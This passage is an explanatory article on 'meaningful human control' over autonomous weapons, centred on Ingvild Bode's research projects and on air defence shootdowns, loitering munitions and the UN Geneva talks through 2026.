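# Meaningful human control in the work of Ingvild Bode and the HuMach project

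## What meaningful human control means, and the projects in which Bode studies it

Meaningful human control is a requirement proposed in the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. It would require people to keep a real say, not merely a formal one, over each use of force. Ingvild Bode, professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, studies what happens to human control in practice. She examines weapons that armies have operated for decades, whereas diplomats have mostly treated human control as a question about weapons that armies may build in future. Bode argues that the routine use of existing weapons has already made a small human role seem normal.

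### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 through the policy paper *Killer Robots*. Its publisher, Article 36, is a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, and the paper responded to the British government. A month earlier, a defence minister had assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without referring to a human superior. The ministry held that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war, a position compatible with the minister's assurance only if "human control" meant very little.

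The organisation Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, however autonomous the weapon, so a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing. The word "meaningful" was meant to close that gap, and Article 36 set three requirements for each individual attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, and what the weapon will do there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Control stops being meaningful if one activation leads to several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

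The proposal arose from a worry that growing autonomy in weapons may gradually erode the expectation that people control when, where and how they use them. Existing law on the use of force implies this expectation, as Article 36 (2014) told diplomats the following year.

Many states accepted the phrase more readily than calls for a ban. In their 2019 essay *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this partly to its simplicity and partly to an ambiguity that made it acceptable to governments with opposed positions. Negotiators could also debate control without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins, a question that had become a way of avoiding the subject. Britain, for example, defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction". Critics thought no realistic weapon would reach that threshold, as Bode and Watts (2021) recount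 in *Meaning-less Human Control*, and the definition made it hard to tell what Britain thought of the less sophisticated weapons that were close to development.

The ambiguity meant that nobody had to agree on the content, and Amoroso and Tamburrini judged the requirement little more than an "empty box". According to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, speakers soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", so some meant control over weapon systems in general and others meant control over the selection and attack of targets. The difference matters because a state could plausibly claim control over weapon systems in general on the basis of careful testing and procurement alone. Article 36 (2015) was also surprised to hear some states complain that the concept was vague while they, or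 others like them, promised that weapons would always stay under human control.

In July 2025, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince found in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* that states had still not formulated a legally binding principle of meaningful human control, and that official wording varied. The US Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the UK Ministry of Defence asks for an "appropriate form of human involvement". They also asked twelve experts from the military, engineering, philosophy and human factors research to compare eight systems, including a car, a remotely piloted drone and a munition that seeks out radars. The experts often agreed on which systems resembled each other, but gave very different reasons.

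States debate these issues mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts open to every state in the treaty has held the talks. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the group has a mandate to examine emerging technologies related to these weapons.

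### Three components, and one invented drone

Bode and Watts base their account of meaningful human control on two 2020 publications, one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the other by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which leads civil society's push for a treaty. They identify three components in these publications: limits on the weapon's technology, limits on the conditions of its use, and human-machine interaction, meaning how operators and the system divide tasks and influence each other's tasks during use.

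For example, suppose an army has a small armed drone that takes off from a truck and searches for tanks by their heat and shape.

The drone's designers can limit the technology, for example by restricting the target profile to one class of tank and adding a fail-safe that disarms the drone after twenty minutes in the air. Such limits help only so far, because heat and shape are stand-ins for the thing the army wants to hit. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) illustrated this with real sensor-fused weapons, which search a set area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches, which might be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus.

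The commander can limit where and when the drone searches. If it may search only four square kilometres of open desert for fifteen minutes, just after scouts have checked the area, the commander can reasonably be expected to know what else is there. If it may search a whole district for six hours, the commander has much less control, even though the software is the same, because a bus, for example, may have arrived since the launch.

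According to Bode and Watts, while the drone is flying, the operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, and know enough about the situation on the ground to notice a mistake. The operator must also be able to question the proposed target instead of simply trusting it, and to abort.

Both 2020 publications treat all three components as necessary for control, without ranking them. Bode and Watts put human-machine interaction first because it concerns control at the point of use. One argument against this ranking is that a tight search area and a short timer protect bystanders even when the operator is not paying attention. For such reasons, Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept humans having only a veto over purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, although by default they would require a human to choose each target. But Bode and Watts base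 their view on air defence systems, which have shot down airliners despite working within tight limits of this sort.

The drone also illustrates two terms used throughout the debate. An operator in the loop must approve each attack, so the drone sends an image of a possible tank and keeps circling until the operator says yes. An operator on the loop supervises and can stop an attack, so the drone reports a target and dives ten seconds later unless the operator calls it off. If the drone has no radio link, the operator's role ends at launch.

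Writers differ on where "in the loop" ends and "on the loop" begins. Bode and Watts use the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale and reserve "in the loop" for people who deliberate about a target themselves or choose one from a list. They class an operator who approves a target the program has selected as "on the loop", because a system running at machine speed leaves so little time that the power to approve becomes a brief chance to object.

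Neither label indicates the quality of the decision. Article 36 had recognised this by November 2013, noting that someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but has no meaningful control.

### Norms that grow out of routine

Bode's own contribution starts from the concept of a norm, by which she means a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not anyone has written it down. A norm need not be good, and in an interview with Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, she gives the example of slavery, which was once considered appropriate and now looks utterly inappropriate. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) uses the concept more broadly than many scholars of international relations do. In her account, people's ideas of what is appropriate may come from justice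 or law, but also from what works efficiently or what they have seen so often that it seems normal.

That allows for norms that come from operational practices, which are repeated ways of designing weapons, training people for them and using them, mostly out of public view. The drone example illustrates how such practices might produce a norm. Engineers give the operator ten seconds to object, because a slower drone would lose moving targets. Instructors then train crews to work within that limit, and other armies buy the drone and copy the training. The designers of the next model start from ten seconds, though no government has argued in public at any stage that ten seconds is enough to judge whether to kill someone.

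Customary international law sounds similar, but it requires a general practice that states accept as law. Nobody in the example claims a legal right to a ten-second window, so the window would not count as customary law. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) describes human control as a principle whose substance is currently unsettled. States have repeatedly endorsed human control, oversight or judgement in declarations, while patterns of use have been setting how much of it counts as enough. Her main theoretical statement of the argument is the journal article *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode 2023).

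Bode's argument depends heavily on her broad definition of "norm". Routine practice shows what militaries do, but it does not by itself show that they regard it as right. Bode narrows this gap by counting what is usual as one source of what is appropriate. A reader who reserves "norm" for obligations could accept everything she reports about weapons and still call the result a habit. That habit would still be worth worrying about, because the next generation of designers would inherit it.

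The other difficulty is that secrecy prevents Bode's team from observing most of the practices it writes about, especially in Russia and China. According to Ruigrok, the researchers reconstruct these practices from manufacturers' brochures and press releases, company interviews, comparable civilian systems, and informal talks with diplomats and experts. Accidents have been unusually informative because people spoke up afterwards and more reports appeared on how the systems worked.

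### Bode and the three projects

Bode studied the United Nations and the law on the use of force before she turned to weapons. Her staff page, Center for War Studies' *Ingvild Bode*, lists work on the Security Council and on peacekeeping, and a 2014 book with Aiden Warren about the American challenge to international law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2018 she and Hendrik Huelss published an article on autonomous weapons and changing norms. A grant from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust supported a first project on the subject from 2018 to 2021. She now directs the Center for War Studies at her university.

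AutoNorms, the project behind most of the evidence, ran from August 2020 to July 2025 with a Starting Grant of about 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council. Both this grant and the Rowntree money supported the 2021 air defence report. *The role of AI in warfare*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the original plan, which started from the observation that states already used more than 130 systems able to track targets autonomously. Bode proposed to study how norms emerge and change in practice in the United States, China, Japan and Russia, looking at the military, international politics, technology with both civilian and military uses, and popular images of AI. The project later added France and India. By early 2025 the team had reached its central finding, recorded in CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, that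 operational practices are producing a norm under which a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force is considered appropriate and normal.

AutoPractices tried to apply the finding. It ran from June 2024 to December 2025 on a Proof of Concept grant, which the European Research Council awards for developing the results of earlier projects. The idea was that if practices make norms, designers, trainers and users could make a better norm by changing what they do, without waiting for a treaty. The team surveyed and interviewed soldiers, lawyers, engineers, academics and campaigners, and held two workshops. By July 2025 it had counted 47 participants. In *Map of Practices*, Nadibaidze (2025) gives the project's definition of human agency, which is the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can alter how the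 system is used. The resulting toolkit, published in 2026, recommends among other things that users be able to check a system's outputs against other intelligence and challenge them, and that users' concerns reach the people who design and test the system.

HuMach, the current project, runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028 with DKK 5.8 million from the Independent Research Fund Denmark, according to Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024). Bode and her colleagues are asking how agency in warfare changes when people and machines share it, and what rules that would call for. They study this through the "responsible AI" policies of some Western states. A central term is deliberative space, which Bode explained to Jørgensen (2023), in *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode*, as the extent to which soldiers can critically assess or question an AI system's output. HuMach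 therefore extends the AutoNorms argument. The air defence findings appeared three years before HuMach began, so they are not among its results.

A common thesis of this work is that a person can stay in the loop without having real control. Speaking in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026) called this nominal human control, meaning that a person appears to be in control but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to exercise it. Suppose one operator supervises thirty of the invented drones, none of which can attack without approval. Each sends a grainy heat image labelled "tank" and gives the operator a few seconds to answer. The log would record a human decision behind every strike, but the operator would approve almost everything, having no grounds to refuse. If real weapons work like this, a rule that requires only a person in the loop would permit them.

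## Air defence systems and loitering munitions: how control weakens while a person stays in charge

Bode's main evidence that a person can stay in charge and still lose control comes from air defence systems, which find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. An estimated 89 states operate them. For their 2021 report, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 of these systems and examined cases in which a crew shot down the wrong aircraft.

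The systems all work in roughly the same way. Radar detects an object, and software compares its speed and course with stored profiles and known flight routes. Some systems also send a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If the object counts as a threat, a launcher fires at it. In manual mode an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode the system can fire at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it.

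### The catalogue

Eleven of the 28 systems are close-in weapons, the last line of defence for a ship or base. Another eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts compiled the entries from published sources, including defence ministries' factsheets and existing databases. They had no direct measure of human control, so they recorded two proxies: how quickly a system in automatic mode can fire after detecting a target, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several close-in weapons, including the Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds to fire. The Russian S-400, an area defence system, reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once.

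Bode and Watts acknowledge several limits of this material besides the usual secrecy. Manufacturers and governments mean different things by "autonomous" and are unlikely to publicise failed tests. Outsiders also know little about the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a crew may fire. Under these rules, a system that can fire automatically may seldom do so. Bode and Watts therefore call their entries indicative. The catalogue shows what the weapons can reportedly do, and Bode and Watts turned to accidents to find out what operators actually did.

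### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and weapons, and no Aegis cruiser had been in combat before. The crew had reason to be nervous, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had decided not to fire, and the navy had since given its commanders more freedom to shoot.

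The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter heading straight for them and sent warnings on military and civilian channels. The pilot was probably not listening to those channels, but the crew took the silence as a further sign of hostility.

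Aegis had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131. The number 4474 passed to an American attack aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain, Will Rogers, did not know this. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have found an aircraft losing height. The crew told Rogers that the approaching aircraft was descending, although the ship's display showed it climbing, and the officer in charge of air defence did not check. At 10:51, four minutes after the airliner had appeared, Rogers decided to fire.

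A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data through a link between the ships, but did not carry Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. His specialists recognised the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment that the Vincennes launched its missiles.

Pentagon investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that combat stress had probably contributed significantly. Some analysts call this a case of "under-trust" because the crew disregarded correct information. Bode and Watts attribute it to the way people and machine worked together, because the system reassigned a number without the captain's knowledge and presented a great deal of data to people who had never used the system in battle. The navy seems to have partly agreed, since after seven years of research it changed the Aegis displays to remove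 obvious sources of error.

But the case supports only part of their argument. Rogers weighed the reports and gave the order himself, so he was not a passive supervisor. Another captain, on the Sides, reached the right decision from the same data.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that entered service in the 1980s. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between the two shootings, a Patriot locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery in response.

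This time the first error was in the Patriot's software, which compared the Tornado's flight with its stored profiles and classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the classification criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The system then sent an identification query and received no answer, and the investigators listed the state of the Tornado's identification equipment among the contributing factors. To the crew, the jet therefore appeared to be an incoming missile that had not been identified as friendly, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

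The crew might have doubted the label if they had known how unreliable it was. The army knew that the identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises, but it treated the misclassifications as a software problem that it would soon fix and did not explain them to operators. A reporter who travelled with Patriot units described screens that showed missiles where nothing was flying.

The army had also reduced crews' training and experience since the 1991 Gulf War because it had come to trust the automatic mode. That trust rested partly on doubtful official statistics, according to which the Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the overall share below 9%.

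Bode and Watts write that American forces used the Patriot in automatic mode in both wars. Once an operator has set the system to "ready" in this mode, it can open fire by itself, and the operator has a few seconds to veto. According to the British account of the Tornado shooting, however, the crew launched the missile. This makes little difference to the argument about control, because the crew had almost no information except the machine's classification.

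Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that "a warm body" at the control station is enough to satisfy the requirement.

A footnote in the study describes an exception to the steady decline in human control. After the shootings, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force before firing. This restored some human control but made the system less useful. According to Hawley, the requirement "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a request.

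### Two more airliners

A Buk missile fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. A Buk launcher normally operates with a radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but this one seems to have operated alone. Its crew had no link to civilian air traffic data and probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Bode and Watts say the level of human control remains uncertain. The case is weak evidence about automation, because a crew lacking the same information could have made the same mistake with an entirely manual weapon.

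On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran with a Tor-M1 system, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq hours earlier, and the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian account, the operator could not get through to request permission to fire, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, since airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would not have confused them. If they are right, the case is poor evidence that crews defer to machines, though it is good evidence of how time pressure affects them.

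### How the operator loses control

Bode and Watts identify a common mechanism in these cases, drawing also on research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Designers hand detection, tracking and classification to software because it is faster, and the operator who used to do this work now watches the system do it. Bode describes the result as a mixture of too little work and too much, because operators have nothing useful to do for long periods and must then act very quickly. Their attention drifts, and when an alarm comes they have to work out what is happening from scratch. An army review of the Patriot shootings identified this lack of vigilance as a key factor.

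Operators also stop understanding the machine. The Patriot used more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle, and someone who no longer classifies targets has little basis for judging whether the software has classified one correctly. Even an operator who suspects an error may not have time to check. The authors consider the remaining job both minimal and impossibly complex, because operators do very little except catch the errors of a system they cannot follow.

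The authors call such control "meaningless" in two senses. It lacks significance when the decision is made, because the operator cannot deliberate about the target. It has also lost meaning over time, because each upgrade has moved a little more of the decision to the machine.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: the operator must understand how the system functions, understand the situation well enough, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions, even though they could have declined to fire. Bode and Watts want a treaty to make all three compulsory. They consider rigorous training necessary but insufficient, because even a well-trained crew may have only seconds to decide.

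### The case for speed

Militaries automated air defence because the threats became faster. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles, and navies then developed close-in weapons that could react to missiles flying low over the water. Automation had begun earlier in the United States, where SAGE, an early computer network for air defence, came to send updates directly to the units that fired, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021).

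Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that at today's speeds there was "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. Hawley, one of the Patriot's sharpest critics, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to be in the loop. Holding fire can also kill people, as it did on the Stark.

Bode and Watts reply that the demand for faster reactions works like a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that states should pause the process while they debate and regulate it. They add that militaries, too, want to avoid shooting down airliners and their own jets. Clear legal standards would also help operators, who now tend to be blamed for "human error" when the system's design made failure likely.

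This is a reasonable case against further automation, but it does not settle what a captain should do about a missile six seconds away. Applied strictly to each shot, the three conditions would seem to rule out automatic mode even then. An obvious compromise is to rely on the earlier human decision to switch that mode on, and to allow it only when and where no airliner could be in range. Bode and Watts accept that such limits matter, but do not think they can replace control at the moment of firing.

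### What the failures can prove

Bode and Watts chose these incidents because they were prominent failures with unusually good documentation. Studying them is a sensible way to learn how control breaks down, but it cannot show how often it does. Bode and Watts give a rate only for the Patriot, whose two friendly-fire shootings made up 18% of its 11 engagements in the 2003 operation. For the other systems, they don't count the correct engagements or the times an operator stopped a wrong one. None of the failures involved a close-in weapon, although the six-second reaction times are for those weapons. Crews in the accidents had between ten seconds and four minutes to react.

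The claim that control has declined also needs a measure of earlier control to compare with. The study describes Second World War gunners who tracked aircraft by hand, and it traces upgrades since then, but it does not measure how much control earlier crews had or how often they hit the wrong aircraft. Bode and Watts mention Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as a similar case, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot that airliner down in 1983, so people can make this kind of mistake without an automated air defence system.

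Some campaigners for regulation see air defence as relatively unproblematic. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that such weapons are easier to control because their users know roughly where force will fall, are close enough to notice changes and switch the weapon off, and can understand a target profile as simple as a projectile in the sky. These reasons fit a ship's gun firing at a missile over open sea better than a Patriot battery that shares the sky with friendly jets, which can match a profile meant for missiles, as the Tornado did.

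The Patriot shootings are good evidence that the mechanism Bode and Watts describe is real, but the study is much weaker evidence that human control has declined across air defence in general.

### Loitering munitions

PAX and Bode agree that newer weapons pose a harder problem. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles an area, looks for a target, then crashes into it and explodes, much like the hypothetical drone described earlier. Armies have used them in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and Bode and Watts (2023) argue that they set problematic precedents for human control.

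*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts 2023), another AutoNorms report, makes this argument more fully and catalogues 24 types of loitering munition that at least 16 states have acquired. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, designed to destroy radars. Its operator chooses a search area, and it flies there and scans for radar signals on stored frequencies. If it finds a match, it can dive onto the source without human approval. If the radar stops transmitting, it can break off and resume circling. The manufacturer advertises a flight time of nine hours and a communication range of 200 kilometres.

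The types that attack people or armoured vehicles can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,850 square kilometres, although an operator can set a smaller search area. Fourteen of the 24 types have target profiles for people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities.

Loitering munitions weaken control in a different way from air defence systems. A Patriot crew knows where its weapon is but has too little time, while someone who launches a loitering munition may have hours but may not know where it will strike or what will have moved into the area by then. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once, which would leave little attention for each target.

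The same features can also strengthen control. Many recent types carry a camera, so the operator can inspect the target and call off the attack if a civilian appears, which is impossible with a mortar shell. Most manufacturers say that a person approves every strike. Bode and Watts largely accept this, and describe the ability to attack without approval as latent in many models. They therefore conclude, more cautiously than in 2021, that human control over particular strikes is potentially "more nominal than meaningful". They also acknowledge that missing data fundamentally limits what they can know about the quality of that control.

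Their recommendations include limits on the area and duration of a search and a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. They also urge states to keep the "current standard" of direct human assessment of each strike. In doing so, they concede that practice has produced at least one standard they want to protect.

A dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 shows how hard it is to establish whether every army observes that standard. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the weapon in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission in full. But Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning software, and that facial recognition had been mentioned as a possible addition.

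The advertising undermines STM's denial but does not prove the panel's account, because a company may exaggerate what its product can do and an army may leave a function switched off. Bode presents the case as an example of uncertainty about human control and does not claim that an autonomous attack took place.

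## The UN talks on autonomous weapons: unspoken practice against public debate

In her 2023 article for the *European Journal of International Relations*, Bode examines how the routine use of existing weapons and the diplomats' debate in Geneva affect each other. She calls ideas of what is appropriate "practice-based" if they grow out of designing weapons, operating them and training crews, and "public-deliberative" if people state and debate them in public, as states do at the UN. She finds that the Geneva talks did not scrutinise the reduced human role that practice had made seem acceptable.

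### How a practice becomes a norm

The process starts with design. Bode and Huelss (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, use the example of a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. Designers must decide how closely an object has to match it. A loose profile misses fewer real targets, which armies want, but it also matches more objects that nobody meant to hit. Whoever sets the acceptable error rate therefore decides how much risk bystanders will bear, as well as making a technical choice.

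Training and use add assumptions about people, such as the common one that a more autonomous weapon requires less of its crew. The Patriot required more expertise from its operators, but according to Bode and Huelss such assumptions still influence how much crews trust a system and what part they play in its decisions. As crews repeat the same routine over the years, they may come to see it as normal, then acceptable, and perhaps even desirable.

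To describe this last step, Bode and Huelss distinguish normality, a sense of what is usual, from normativity, a sense of what ought to be done. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguished between legal norms and norms that people derive from what is average. Bode and Huelss argue that normality can give rise to normativity, whereas researchers usually assume that states first agree on what is right and then act accordingly. In the earlier drone example, ten seconds to object would come to seem like the proper amount of time, and an engineer who proposed two minutes would have to justify it.

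Software can also treat what is usual as a standard and departures from it as grounds for suspicion. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, searched mobile phone data for unusual patterns of movement that might indicate terrorists. It wrongly identified the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan as a member of Al Qaeda, apparently because he travelled in unusual patterns for his reporting. The programme did not automate the decision to kill anyone.

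Most research on international norms has focused on what happens in public. Early studies followed campaigners who persuaded states to adopt a norm, and treated the process as finished once the norm became law. Later scholars, including Antje Wiener, showed that norms keep changing as people apply and dispute them, and that people can dispute a norm through actions as well as words. Bode and Huelss accept this, but point out that even the actions in these studies took place in some kind of public setting, which is much easier to observe than a design office or a training range.

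A researcher who starts with the public debate about a weapon can miss years of earlier use. Armies had used anti-personnel mines widely since the Second World War, for example, but public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, and the treaty banning them followed in 1997. Bode and Huelss find similar delays with submarines, chemical and nuclear weapons, and cluster munitions.

### Four ways public debate can meet practice

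Bode and Huelss distinguish four ways a public debate can respond to a norm that has grown out of practice. They give an explicit example of only one, collision, but landmines and the Geneva talks can illustrate the others.

In negative acknowledgement, people in the public debate draw attention to the harm a practice does. Bode and Huelss think this has the best chance of changing the practice, because practitioners may reconsider it or new rules may require them to stop. The campaign against landmines is an example. How much the practice changes depends on whether the rules are binding and on how states verify and implement them.

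Positive acknowledgement means that participants in the public debate confirm a practice as appropriate. A delegation that praised an air defence system as a model of human control would be doing this. Practitioners can then be expected to commit more strongly to the practice, since it now has public approval.

Collision occurs when a new public rule rejects a practice that some states continue. Bode and Huelss cite the two main nuclear treaties as an example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while the 2021 treaty prohibits them altogether. The groups of states that have joined the two treaties overlap but differ, and contradictory practices continue side by side.

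Finally, the debate may not address the practice. In that case, Bode and Huelss expect the two processes to run in parallel, with little change in what armies do. An example would be talks about future autonomous weapons in which no one mentions the loitering munitions already in service.

Several of these responses can occur at once, and they can change over time. This is realistic, but it makes the scheme hard to test because some mixture of the four responses will fit almost any outcome.

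### What Bode found in Geneva

Bode observed the Geneva talks from 2017 to 2021 and interviewed experts. In her law article, she reports that states treated existing weapons in three ways, if they addressed them at all. They ignored the precedents these weapons set, described autonomous weapons as a potential future problem (which she calls distancing), or held up existing systems as a "gold standard" of direct human control. *Which practices shape norms?* (Asser Institute, 2021), an earlier version of the argument, mentioned only ignoring and, "to a more limited extent", positive acknowledgement, so open praise was probably less common than silence.

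The British definition quoted earlier shows how distancing can work. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it understands "higher-level intent", every weapon now in service falls outside the discussion.

A Turkish statement from September 2026, several years after the sessions Bode observed, comes closer to positive acknowledgement. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgment in the group's draft report set no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that the draft did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits authorised beforehand by a person. The delegate named no weapon, but a ship's close-in gun works much like this. Türkiye was therefore making sure that the new wording would not affect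 at least some current practice.

Bode's reading of silence is less convincing. Many states have said nothing about targeted killing, the deliberate killing of selected individuals such as terrorist suspects, and in her law article she declines to treat their silence as support, arguing that it only adds to the uncertainty. Yet she concludes in the same article that the responses in Geneva, including ignoring a practice, "positively affirm" the norm of reduced control. A diplomat who has never considered whether a Patriot battery is relevant has not endorsed how its crew works. Bode and Huelss are more careful in their 2024 essay, where they expect ignoring a practice only to leave it as it is.

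### The talks by the end of 2026

For its last three years of work, the Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. This let states draft rules without committing to make them binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected the proposals in a "rolling text". The December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the text proposed "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to keep such systems within the law.

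In September 2025, a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later, as the final session ended, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the expert group would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls it heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

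The convention's review conference then met in November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, shows how much support a treaty had among the convention's 128 parties. But the convention decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

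According to Løvold, at about two in the morning on the last night the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument whose legal status they have not settled. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

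States may nevertheless have become a little less inclined to treat autonomous weapons as a future problem. On the last day of the September session, the chair explained that the group's working description depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation chosen by personnel, from a category of targets. If personnel choose only the category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still falls under the description. The radar-hunting Harpy and a Patriot in automatic mode both seem to qualify.

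But the chair named no existing weapon, and Türkiye insisted that the text was only a description and did not bind later discussions. It is also much easier to decide that a Patriot meets a definition than to judge whether its crew has enough time and information to refuse a shot. In Løvold's account, the dispute in November was mainly about the legal form of an instrument. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium complained during the 2026 talks that the "bubble" delegates had built needed to produce something that "connects with the real world". Belgium meant a useful instrument and was not calling for an examination of the weapons already in service.

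### Two scenarios for the law

No provision of the laws of war explicitly requires weapons to remain under human control. Bode suggests that the requirement belongs to the spirit of the law. She quotes the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who thought lawmakers had always assumed that a human would decide whether to use force. Because people had always done so, "there has never been a need to make this assumption explicit". States in Geneva agree that humans must stay in control, so Bode expects some form of control to survive, but she is concerned about its quality.

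She distinguishes the legal order of treaties, declarations and established customary law from a wider normative order, which also includes the interpretations and practices that states accept. States know what to expect of each other, and the law restrains them better, when the two orders match. As the two diverge, a state that wants to use force has more justifications to choose from.

Bode describes two ways this might happen to human control, without saying which she thinks is more likely. One is that practice may gradually change how states understand core legal rules. Two such rules require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Many states hold that only a person can make these judgments. If armies routinely count a ten-second look at a heat image as such a judgment, the rules will come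 to require less, although their wording stays the same.

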